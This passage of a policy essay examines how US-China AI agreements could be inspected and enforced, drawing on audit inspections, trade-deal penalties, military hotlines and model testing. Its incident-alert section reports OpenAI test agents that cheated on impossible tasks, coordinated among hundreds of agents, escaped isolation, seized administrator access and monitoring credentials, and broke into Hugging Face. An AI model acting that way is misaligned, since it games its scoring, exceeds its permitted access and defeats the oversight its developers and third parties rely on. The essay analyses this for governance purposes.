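China had treated the audit papers as a matter of national security since 2009, which weakens the objection about commercial records. It agreed to inspections when secrecy became damaging and the protocol offered some protection for sensitive data. What a government calls secret is therefore partly negotiable. The weights of a frontier model are still a different kind of secret, because a leaked audit file embarrasses one company, whereas a rival that copies the weights can run the whole model the same day. This is a severe form of the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

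Although one-sided, the arrangement proved durable. The PCAOB's access began under Biden and continued through Trump's return to office and renewed trade disputes. A two-way version might be more durable, since each side would lose its own access by blocking the other's. But a dispute over a single inspection in California could then stop the inspections in Shanghai.

### What could carry over to AI developers

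The most useful feature of PCAOB inspections is that they examine the auditor rather than the company. In Alibaba's case, inspectors use the auditor's own working papers to check whether it did its job. An AI inspector could likewise examine the records of whoever tested a model, without examining the model itself.

Suppose each government's testing body can choose five of the other country's frontier models released in the past year. The people who tested those models bring their full records to Singapore: the questions they asked, the models' answers, the scores and any warnings they gave the developer. Inspectors read everything, copy the less sensitive parts and interview the testers without the developer's managers in the room. They can't copy the most dangerous test questions, such as those about making a pathogen, and nobody hands over model weights.

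Several details of the 2022 inspections would fit such a scheme:

- The inspecting side chooses the sample and can add to it after seeing the first files.
- It deliberately includes the kinds of record that the other side has refused before.
- It sets interim deadlines, so that stalling shows up halfway through rather than at the end.
- It publishes a verdict every year, against a list of rights agreed in advance.
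- Officials of the host government attend, which lets both sides describe the inspection as joint.

Holding inspections in a third country would only partly work for AI. Inspectors could review files and interview witnesses there, but to see the computers they would have to visit data centres in places like Guizhou or Texas, where they might see much else.

In both earlier cases, the Americans also knew beforehand what there was to inspect. Every listed company files accounts that name its auditor, and every legal shipment of controlled goods leaves an export record, so inspectors could take a sample from a full list. No such list exists for AI models. A developer could show impeccable records for five released models and not mention a sixth that it uses only internally. Inspectors couldn't find that model from records alone, so they would also need technical checks on computing.

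Audit inspection also relies on settled rules about what auditors must do and record. AI testing has no agreed equivalent, so an inspector who found no record of a test for biological misuse might not know whether the tester had skipped it, considered it unnecessary or filed it under "content security".

The 60-day periods for end-use checks would also be too slow for a model that millions of people could be using within a week. A two-month delay does little harm to an audit, which covers a year that has already ended. Inspections of test records would therefore be much better suited to reviewing each year how well each country's system works than to deciding whether to release a particular model.

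Even a modest scheme would need far more people than CAISI can spare. If all 30 PCAOB staff stayed in Hong Kong for the full nine weeks, inspecting eight audits took more than five person-years, not counting report writing. Amuse on X puts the PCAOB's 2025 budget at $399.7 million, about 27 times CAISI's budget this year. Inspectors would also need to read Chinese and understand model testing, and few people can do both.

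## Enforcement: what follows a breach

If inspectors found that a Chinese or American company had released a model without the promised tests, no court could fine its government. The nearest thing to a court the two countries have shared is the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system. The law professor Daniel Chow, in *A New and Controversial Approach to Dispute Resolution*, accuses Washington of deliberately crippling it. So the injured government has to judge the breach itself, choose the penalty and absorb part of the harm the penalty causes.

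It has five main kinds of penalty to choose from:

- *Withdrawing a matching concession.* Each side gives up something of similar value and takes it back if the other breaks its promise.
- *Snapback.* The parties suspend an existing penalty, such as a tariff, and restore it when one of them finds a breach.
- *Short terms.* The agreement ends on a set date unless both sides renew it, so nobody has to prove anything.
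- *Linkage.* The injured side retaliates in another field, for instance by holding back minerals because of a dispute over chips.
- *Publicity.* The injured side announces the breach, which may cost the other government trust or its companies customers.

The delisting law and the 60-day rule for end-use checks were American laws that pressured Chinese companies. The two governments have also tried to write penalties into bilateral agreements, mostly on trade.

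### The Phase One purchases

On 15 January 2020, the two governments signed the Phase One trade deal, which halted a tariff war. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over the next two years than it would have at 2017 levels. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) breaks this down into $77.7 billion of manufactured goods, $52.4 billion of energy, $37.9 billion of services and $32 billion of farm products.

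China's pledge to buy an extra $200 billion of US exports had a deadline, and anyone could check it against published trade statistics. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics did, and found that China bought $288.8 billion of the $502.4 billion it should have bought in total, or 57 percent, according to The Jakarta Post's *China didn't buy any of $200 billion US exports pledged in deal* (2022). At the 2017 rate, China would have bought $302.4 billion, about $14 billion more than it did, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion.

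Bad faith may explain only part of this. The Congressional Research Service also points to the pandemic and to China's search for other suppliers of food and energy. Bown later told Semafor that the targets had been "completely unrealistic", and penalties can't make a government meet targets it is unable to meet.

China denies that it broke the phase-one trade deal. In a February 2026 statement, its commerce ministry said China had met its obligations despite the pandemic (People's Daily, *China hopes U.S. will view implementation of phase-one trade deal objectively, rationally*). The ministry accused the United States of violating "the spirit of the agreement" by tightening export controls and restricting investment.

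### A dispute procedure with no judge

The *Phase One Agreement* (2020) has a chapter for exactly this kind of quarrel. It works in steps:

1. The complaining government sends a written appeal to a special office in the other government, which has 10 working days to assess it.
2. Designated officials have 21 days from receipt of the appeal to settle the matter. If they fail, a deputy US trade representative and a Chinese vice minister have until day 45.
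3. The complaining side can then take the matter to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier, who must meet within 30 days.
4. If that meeting fails, the two sides discuss a response. If they can't agree on one, the complaining side may suspend one of its own obligations or take some other proportionate measure.
5. An accused government that thinks the other acted in good faith may not retaliate. If it thinks the other acted in bad faith, its remedy is to leave the agreement, which takes 60 days.

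The Office of the US Trade Representative announced the US half of this system a month after the signing (USTR 2020). Appeals are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether the United States ever filed one. Five years after the signing, the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2025) still treated whether the United States should use the procedure as an open question.

In October 2025 Washington instead opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the domestic law behind the original tariffs. In *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation Into China's Implementation Of Phase One Agreement*, the trade lawyer Ted Posner (2025) found it surprising that the official notice did not mention the deal's own dispute chapter. The deadline for the purchases had passed almost four years earlier. Trump was due to meet Xi six days after the investigation opened,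 so it may have been partly a bargaining chip.

The chapter likely achieved so little for several reasons. One, identified in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020) on the day the text came out, is that there was no neutral judge, so each government could decide for itself whether the other had broken the deal. Washington could already impose tariffs on its own judgment, and the new procedure gave China no more reason to accept them.

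A penalty would also have hurt the United States considerably. New tariffs could have restarted the tariff war, and stopping that war was the deal's clearest achievement. If China had called the tariffs an act of bad faith and withdrawn, the United States would also have lost China's promises on trade secrets and forced technology transfer. China had a ready excuse too, since the text requires only consultation when an unforeseeable event delays a government in meeting its obligations.

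China was therefore almost certain to be caught, but being caught had few consequences for it. In the repeated-game model, no amount of monitoring can make up for such weak consequences.

### A truce that expires

Trump and Xi instead agreed to temporary suspensions when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, after another round of tariffs. Each side suspended a 24 percent tariff for a year and kept a 10 percent one. China also paused its newest export restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and many electronics. The United States paused special port fees on Chinese ships and a rule extending its export controls to the affiliates of listed companies. The port-fee suspension ends at 11:59 p.m. on 9 November 2026 (USTR, 2025).

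Under Phase One, a penalty followed only if the injured government acted, whereas under the truce penalties follow unless both governments renew it. An unhappy government can therefore decline to renew without proving a breach. Trump described the arrangement as a deal to renegotiate every year, according to The Diplomat (2025).

At the September 2026 summit, the two presidents extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. China has since extended its suspension of the tariff, port fees and measures against 27 American entities, according to Global Times' *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). The United States extended its pauses on port fees and the affiliates rule.

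The truce has lasted more than a year, longer than many people would have predicted, but the expiry date has not forced full compliance. In a call on 6 November, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained to Vice Premier He Lifeng about China's recent actions, and Greer pressed for "concrete actions" on farm purchases and rare earths. China formalised the extension three days later. The truce includes no penalty smaller than ending it altogether, which would have been out of proportion to slow shipments of magnets.

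The American half of the penalty also lost its legal basis in early 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. If the truce lapses, China can bring back its 24 percent tariff, but Washington would have to use a different law to bring back its own. The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026) reports that the administration plans to use Section 301, and that Beijing has warned it may adjust its tariffs in response. If an AI agreement relied on a presidential order for its penalty, a court could strike that down too.

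### The Board of Trade

The newest arrangement, the US-China Board of Trade, is closest to an exchange of matching concessions. Trump says he and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to form it, although the economist Simon Evenett noted in *The Missing Deliverable* (2026) that nobody announced it at the summit. Evenett judged it modest in scale and thought its most likely purpose was to unwind the 2025 tariffs gradually.

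In September each government proposed lower tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods. The American list includes toys and toasters, and the Chinese list includes corn and cosmetics. Neither government gave the size of the cuts or a starting date, according to The Korea Times' *China, US pledge tariff cuts on $60 bil. of goods* (2026). In November Beijing was tying larger farm purchases to the tariff cuts, VOA reported.

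Withdrawing a single tariff cut could become a better penalty than ending the truce. If China bought too little corn, the United States could raise its tariff on toasters again and leave its other tariffs unchanged. But it can't use this penalty until it has made the cuts. Trump said in Shenzhen that the Board of Trade had already brought "greater balance" to the relationship (Renshaw and Singh, 2026, *Trump says Board of Trade has brought 'greater balance' to US-China ties*), but the lists by themselves don't show that.

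### Chips as a penalty

Advanced chips are the obvious thing to withhold after a breach of an AI agreement, because China wants them and American law controls much of the supply. But *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Greer said the September 2026 talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which it describes as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

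Washington then tightened the controls on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese developers had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which the older rules did not prevent. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, converted from the Commerce Department units given in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from overseas rentals by the end of 2027.

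China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule went against the two leaders' understandings, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* (2026). The rule also strained a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals, as described in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

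The summit went ahead anyway, and according to Bessent, the two presidents reached their understanding on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times reported him as saying that the understanding had nothing to do with competition. So a dispute over chips need not stop the two governments from agreeing on AI safety. But this understanding required little of either side, and a more demanding one might have failed that week.

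A penalty deters a breach only if the other side can avoid it by complying. China had broken no AI commitment when Washington tightened its export controls, and keeping one would not have prevented the tightening. If Washington tightens the controls whatever China does, they can't also serve as a penalty for a breach.

Washington has also sometimes held back from imposing penalties. The Commerce Department was slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Whether China is penalized may therefore not depend on whether it has committed a breach.

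To enforce an AI agreement with chips, Washington would have to promise something in return for compliance. It might license Chinese developers to rent chips overseas if their test records had passed inspection, and cancel the licence of any developer that refused access. The penalty would fall on the company responsible and could take effect within days. But this would give Chinese developers more computing power, which the export controls exist to prevent, and many in Congress think the controls are already too loose. The threat may also weaken over time. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, as it tries to build its own chip industry, though he also thinks that industry is many years behind.

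Other penalties are available, but each has a drawback.

| Possible penalty in an AI agreement | Who could use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sharing test methods | Both | Costs the cheating side little |
| Close the incident channel | Both | Makes the injured side less safe too |
| Restrict chips or rented computing | United States | Washington already does so for other reasons |
| Restrict rare earths | China | Hurts many industries unrelated to AI |
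| Publish the evidence | Both | May expose intelligence sources |
| Resume whatever the agreement limited | Both | May come too late to catch up |

### When the lead can't be taken back

If China buys too few soybeans one year, it can buy more the next. A lead in AI may be harder to reverse, because a government that cheats could use the resulting model to speed up its research and pull further ahead while the other side is still pursuing its complaint.

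American trade officials have had a similar worry about ordinary trade remedies. According to the Congressional Research Service, they thought these remedies came so late in a product's life that China would already dominate the world market, so they wanted to act against industries such as electric vehicles before Chinese firms exported on a large scale.

Suppose both countries promise not to train models above a certain size for a year, and one secretly starts training one in January. The other finds out in May and follows a procedure like the one in the Phase One trade agreement, which the Congressional Research Service says takes 90 days. By the time the procedure ends in August, the cheating side has had seven months to train its model. Cutting the procedure to two weeks would save about two and a half months, but the four months before detection are harder to shorten.

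A commitment can give early warning of a breach by covering a step that comes before a dangerous model exists. For example, each government might have to give notice 60 days before a large training run begins. Failing to give notice would itself be a breach, and the other government could respond while the violator still had months of work ahead. This helps only if the other government can detect unannounced runs.

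The two governments could also divide a large commitment into stages. They could pause for one month, check each other and then decide whether to pause for another. A government that cheated would gain at most the rest of that month plus the time it took the other to notice. In the repeated game, such stages reduce the gain from cheating, so weaker monitoring and smaller penalties may be enough to deter it. Stages don't help if cheating during one short stage could decide the whole race.

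A staged process can also end early. Phase One was supposed to be the first of several agreements, and its negotiators put off most of the questions about Chinese industrial policy. The text required the two sides only to agree on the timing of further talks, and they never reached a Phase Two agreement.

The injured side can limit its losses by keeping its chips installed and its research teams together so that it can restart quickly. If a company can resume training within a week, its rival gains less from a secret head start. But the same readiness also lets the company break the pause itself within a week.

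### The case for signing nothing

Some people conclude that the United States should talk to China about AI but promise nothing. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses two historical examples to argue that dialogue can drift into binding limits that hold back only the side that honours them.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan openly left the treaty in 1934 and began to build without restriction, against rivals that had planned their navies around the treaty's limits for more than a decade.

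The second example is the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew into one of the largest in history while the countries that honoured the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 refrained from developing such weapons. R Street blames both failures on weak verification and weak deterrents to cheating, and thinks both problems are worse for AI. Outsiders can't tell a compliant research programme from a non-compliant one, and there is no measure of AI capability comparable to tonnage for ships.

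Both examples are weaker than they look. The naval treaty required two years' notice, so Japan's withdrawal took effect only at the end of 1936. The United States also had not built all the ships the treaty allowed, and in 1934 Congress had to pass a law to bring the navy up to the limits. American reluctance to spend had limited the navy at least as much as the treaty had.

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention banning them, so the Soviet Union would probably have faced a rival without such weapons even if there had been no convention. Because the convention lacks inspections, its failure is a warning about signing a ban that nobody can check. It is much weaker evidence against agreements with working inspections, such as the one on Chinese audit files.

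Leaving agreements unsigned has its own risks. The Diplomat noted that several informal US-China deals collapsed in 2025 alone because the two sides disagreed about what they had agreed to. Bessent's two versions of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI could cause the same kind of dispute. R Street itself supports crisis channels and voluntary norms, and praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in 1963 by signing a memorandum.

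R Street's objection is much stronger against limits on AI research than against a promise to give notice of training runs. If Washington had accepted limits on research, a clause letting it leave on 60 days' notice would not make up for lost training time. A government that kept a promise to give notice while its rival cheated would have given away some information, but it could stop sending notices the next day.

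## Incident alerts: keeping a channel working during a crisis

Even R Street supports lines of communication for emergencies. The American and Chinese militaries have had such lines for years, but Beijing has often refused to talk during crises, while the equipment has rarely been the problem.

### Why calls go unanswered

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US government said the balloon was spying. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, a secure line the two militaries had set up in 2008. Kimmel recounts that the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said afterwards that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

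According to *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023), Beijing has long withheld military contacts to show displeasure about other issues, then offered to resume them as a bargaining concession. China also pulled back from military contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001.

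Chinese commanders may also have a strategic reason not to provide a dependable crisis line. China objects to American ships and aircraft operating close to its coast, and such a line would make those operations safer. That reasoning applies less to AI, because China would gain little from having to guess why an American model was attacking its computers.

A telephone call between ministers is also easy to refuse. Both ministers have to agree to speak, and declining makes a political point. A written alert only needs one duty officer to send it and another to receive it, however angry their ministers are. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked this way, using teleprinters rather than telephones.

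### The maritime agreement of 1998

The oldest US-China arrangement for avoiding military accidents is the *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* and China's Ministry of National Defense (1998), usually called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, with an admiral or general leading each delegation. Expert working groups study topics that both sides have approved, such as how ships should communicate when they meet. Either side can skip a meeting with written notice and leave the agreement with three months' notice.

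The agreement has no crisis line and no duty to report a collision. The two sides can hold a special meeting about a particular problem, but only if both want one. After the EP-3 collision in April 2001, they didn't hold one until September.

China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The previous round was held online in December 2021, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2021). Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume the talks, and officers met in Honolulu in April 2024. The two militaries had therefore gone more than two years without a meeting, including during the balloon incident.

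The talks have been steadier since. In November 2024 China refused a meeting of defence ministers because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but the maritime talks went ahead. The Vietnamese research site Nghiên cứu Biển Đông attributes this to their flexible, low-level format. Officers met again in April and November 2025, a year of trade tension, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says* (2025).

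China and the US held their latest military maritime safety talks in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, overlapping with the Trump-Xi summit in Shenzhen. They reviewed how well they had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Earlier that month, a separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington and discussed adding channels, 聯合新聞網 reported.

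Keeping the talks at a low level has probably helped them continue, but it did not prevent them from being interrupted in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they have not faced as serious a dispute since. The meetings also review the previous year's encounters, so neither side can use them to warn the other about a current one.

### What the American and Soviet navies did differently

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and some collided. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. The agreement barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and required ships shadowing another to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Each side was generally to give three to five days' notice of actions that would endanger ships or aircraft.

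The agreement also required each navy to tell the other about collisions and other incidents. The US Navy informed the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet navy informed the US attaché in Moscow. The two navies met every year to review complaints, and the agreement renewed automatically every three years unless one side gave notice.

The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. In 1985 a dispute over a Soviet sentry's killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed the review but did not end the process. US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that year that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement was not the only reason for the decline, since both navies had their own reasons to avoid collisions.

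It also did not stop deliberate clashes. In February 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there.

The US-China maritime talks face a similar dispute over whether American ships should be in certain waters at all. China's navy used its statement on the November 2025 talks to criticise American patrols in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. So the Soviet agreement might not have worked as well with China. But its duty to inform a named office and its yearly review would suit an AI channel. The review gives the people on both ends a reason to get to know each other before anything goes wrong.

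### What is known about the AI channel

The public text on the AI incident channel agreed at the September 2026 summit includes neither feature. Most of the detail has come from Bessent. Stanciuc reported that Bessent first proposed that the governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, and presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. By November he was describing a direct way to "swiftly" notify the other government of a serious incident involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

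| Question | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | US proposal: a national security event; later, a "serious" incident | An agreed definition |
| Who staffs the line? | Nothing | Named offices, hours and languages |
| How fast must an alert go? | Bessent: "swiftly" | A deadline, and the moment the clock starts |
| What must an alert contain? | Nothing | A list of facts |
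| What must the receiver do? | Nothing | A duty to acknowledge, answer or hold back |

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China shares this concern and suggests that the two sides rehearse incidents together. The channel's most valuable message may therefore be a short one, in which a government admits that a system from its country is attacking the other country's computers and explains that nobody ordered the attack.

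### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how the agents behaved.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. But some had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

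Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered the system or who was responsible. It had also told law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

A monitoring alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials and said it had found an OpenAI server name in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

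The threshold determines when an alert to Beijing would have been due. The table combines METR's findings with the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Possible threshold | When it was crossed | When someone knew |
|---|---|---|
| A model gets onto the internet without permission | By 26 May | Late May: an internal OpenAI team |
| A model takes control of its developer's own systems | 26 June | 5 July: OpenAI's security responders |
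| AI agents of unknown origin break into a company | 11 July | By 16 July: Hugging Face |
| A developer's model breaks into another organisation | 9 July, at a customer of the cloud company Modal | 20 July: OpenAI |
| A national security event | Unclear | Depends on which official decides |

The first threshold would have given the most warning, but it would produce so many alerts about minor escapes that officials would soon stop reading them. The second has a similar problem. Under the fourth, an alert required within 24 hours of discovery would have been due on 21 July, the day OpenAI made the incident public. Beijing would have learned of it a few hours before the public at most, and by then the attack had been over for eight days.

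The national security threshold might never have been met. Both companies are American, and neither METR nor OpenAI describes damage to a government or to critical infrastructure. But an earlier incident did involve a foreign government. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and evaluation, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September.

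If the agents had instead found passwords for a Chinese cloud company, Chinese investigators would have seen thousands of actions, some traceable to an American AI company's server. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions. Beijing could easily have concluded that an American intelligence agency was responsible, and OpenAI could not have corrected the mistake for another week because it didn't yet know what its agents had done.

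A channel that carries only alerts would have been useless during that week, because Beijing would have needed to ask the US side whether a particular server was theirs. OpenAI and Hugging Face established the connection in roughly this way on 20 July, by comparing credentials. The right to ask such questions, with a deadline for answering, may matter more than the duty to alert.

Washington might also have had trouble answering. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before it heard from OpenAI, according to Reuters reporting carried by CTech. So the FBI could have known about the attack but not who was responsible, while OpenAI had not yet recognised its own agents. No general federal law required OpenAI to report what it found to the government, and California's reporting law allows 15 days for most incidents. To keep a promise to alert Beijing within a day, the US would need a domestic rule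 requiring companies to alert Washington sooner than that.

Better monitoring would help more than a better telephone line. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. Its staff had also missed earlier chances. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to the test and saw that agents were using the message board, but decided the test could continue.

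### What OpenAI would have feared to reveal

On 20 July OpenAI was still removing the agents from its network. They had gained administrator access to part of it the day before and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI reported that the family of research models was shut down and their weights secured only by 23 July. From a detailed alert on 20 July, a foreign government would have learned that a leading AI company's research network was compromised, three days before that work was finished.

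The main model involved was also an internal one that OpenAI had not intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. An honest description of it would have told Chinese developers something about OpenAI's research. OpenAI restricted what METR's report could reveal, allowing only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removing some figures to protect intellectual property.

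OpenAI used Artifactory, a program made by JFrog, to supply software to its agents, and the agents had exploited flaws in it. OpenAI reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July, but the agents went on to use others. Describing an unrepaired flaw to Beijing would have given Chinese hackers a way into other organisations that use the program. A Chinese laboratory in the same position would also face China's limits on sharing undisclosed flaws with foreigners.

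Most of this information would not have helped the receiver in the first few hours. A Chinese network operator would have needed to know that an AI system was active, which addresses and stolen accounts it was using, whether OpenAI had stopped it, and whom to call. An alert could have included all of this without naming the model or describing how it got out.

The explanation usually has to come after the alert. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, made three visits and published on 26 August, but it had still not examined how training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A commitment could call for a few facts within 24 hours and a fuller account after a month or two.

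### Blame

A government that sends an alert admits that something went wrong in its country, and the other government might use the admission against it. The usual remedy is no-fault wording, stating that an alert is not an admission of responsibility. The nuclear accident convention of 1986, which governments negotiated after the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about Chernobyl, is a good precedent. Under it, a country must give notice when a release of radioactive material could have significant safety effects in another country. Because the duty depends on the effect abroad, the country can notify others before anyone has decided who was at fault.

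No-fault wording between governments wouldn't protect a company at home. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August, and other states had told it to preserve documents. A Chinese developer would have more to fear from Washington, which could put it on the Entity List. To make the wording credible, the United States would have to promise not to penalise a Chinese company because of an alert from Beijing, though it could still act on evidence it found independently. Congress would probably dislike that promise, but without it Chinese companies would have good reason to hide incidents from Beijing as well as Washington.

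METR's investigators recognised the same difficulty. They wrote that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgments about the text, though they stand by their findings.

One country might also send far more alerts than the other. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. If every break-in at another organisation, in any country, required an alert, Washington might have had to send Beijing several in a few months. If Beijing sent none, Americans would not know whether Chinese models behaved better, Chinese companies had failed to notice incidents, or Beijing was withholding alerts. Requiring alerts only for incidents that affect the other country would reduce this problem, because the receiving government would often have its own evidence.

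### Silence

The objection with the most historical support is that nobody will use the line. Kimmel thinks the balloon call may preview what would happen to an AI hotline. The standard remedy is to send routine test messages. Operators in Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour, often with passages of literature, so each side knew that the equipment worked and that someone was awake at the other end.

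Even if the line passes its tests, Beijing may not let anyone answer it during a dispute over Taiwan. Designers can make refusal harder to hide and less useful as a protest. The governments could authorize duty officers to acknowledge any message without asking a minister. They could publish each month how many tests each side had answered, so that a suspension would soon be visible. They could also agree that an alert counts as delivered when it arrives, so that neither government could later use having declined the call as an excuse.

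It would also help to separate the line from the SI Dialogue, which is tied to the trade talks. Duty officers should keep staffing the line even if one side cancels a meeting over tariffs or chips. The line also should not lapse with a change of administration, as the Geneva talks did.

The channel also needs technical staff at both ends, because a diplomat who receives a list of server addresses can't tell whether it describes a harmless test or an attack in progress. A mismatch of specialists and diplomats like the one at Geneva would be much worse in an emergency. But expertise isn't enough. The OpenAI responders who let the test continue on 27 June presumably understood the system better than any government official would, yet they still needed a written threshold for stopping it. Officials on an incident line would need one too.

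## A commitment to test models before release

The test that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face was one of many that developers run to learn what a model can do before they release it. In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare their testing methods, The Straits Times reported. Comparing methods is the least the two governments could promise. They could also promise to test their own models, run the same test, or let someone else do the testing. Each further promise would let both sides check more but put more of their secrets at risk.

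### Testing in the United States

American developers do most of the testing themselves, and the government takes part by invitation. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older agreements, which brought the number of major labs taking part to five, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among them. The tests check whether models can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons.

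Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its *safeguards* weakened or removed. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from answering dangerous requests, such as training it to refuse or adding a filter to the conversation. Weakening or removing them lets testers see capabilities that the model's refusals or filters would otherwise hide. CAISI's announcement included no results.

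In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the standards "morally binding". *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an opinion article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that the accord does not require companies to inform regulators and sets no reporting deadlines. The voluntary framework that followed the June executive order tests hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), so it would not help with a promise about biology.

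### Testing in China

China requires testing for AI services offered to the public. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes a system of mandatory registration and testing that regulators keep revising, backed by technical standards from experts in industry, universities and government. The early rules dealt with what AI might say online and whether it would disrupt existing information controls. Later rules cover companion chatbots and labels for AI-generated content, and safeguards for AI agents are beginning to appear.

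Chinese developers must therefore test their models, but mostly for risks other than extreme ones. Research institutes do much of the work on extreme risks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its own tests for these risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. The government may also be closing the gap. Delo reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) recently called for safety testing and protection against loss of control. Officials from the CAC and the state planning agency have also visited laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

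Chinese companies publish little about their models' dangerous abilities. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, joined the corporate pledges made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. When it released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, it reported no results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

### Washington already tests Chinese models

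CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission because the company had published the model's weights. CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own servers. According to NIST, Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI published at least two such evaluations in July, despite the June halt on its publications.

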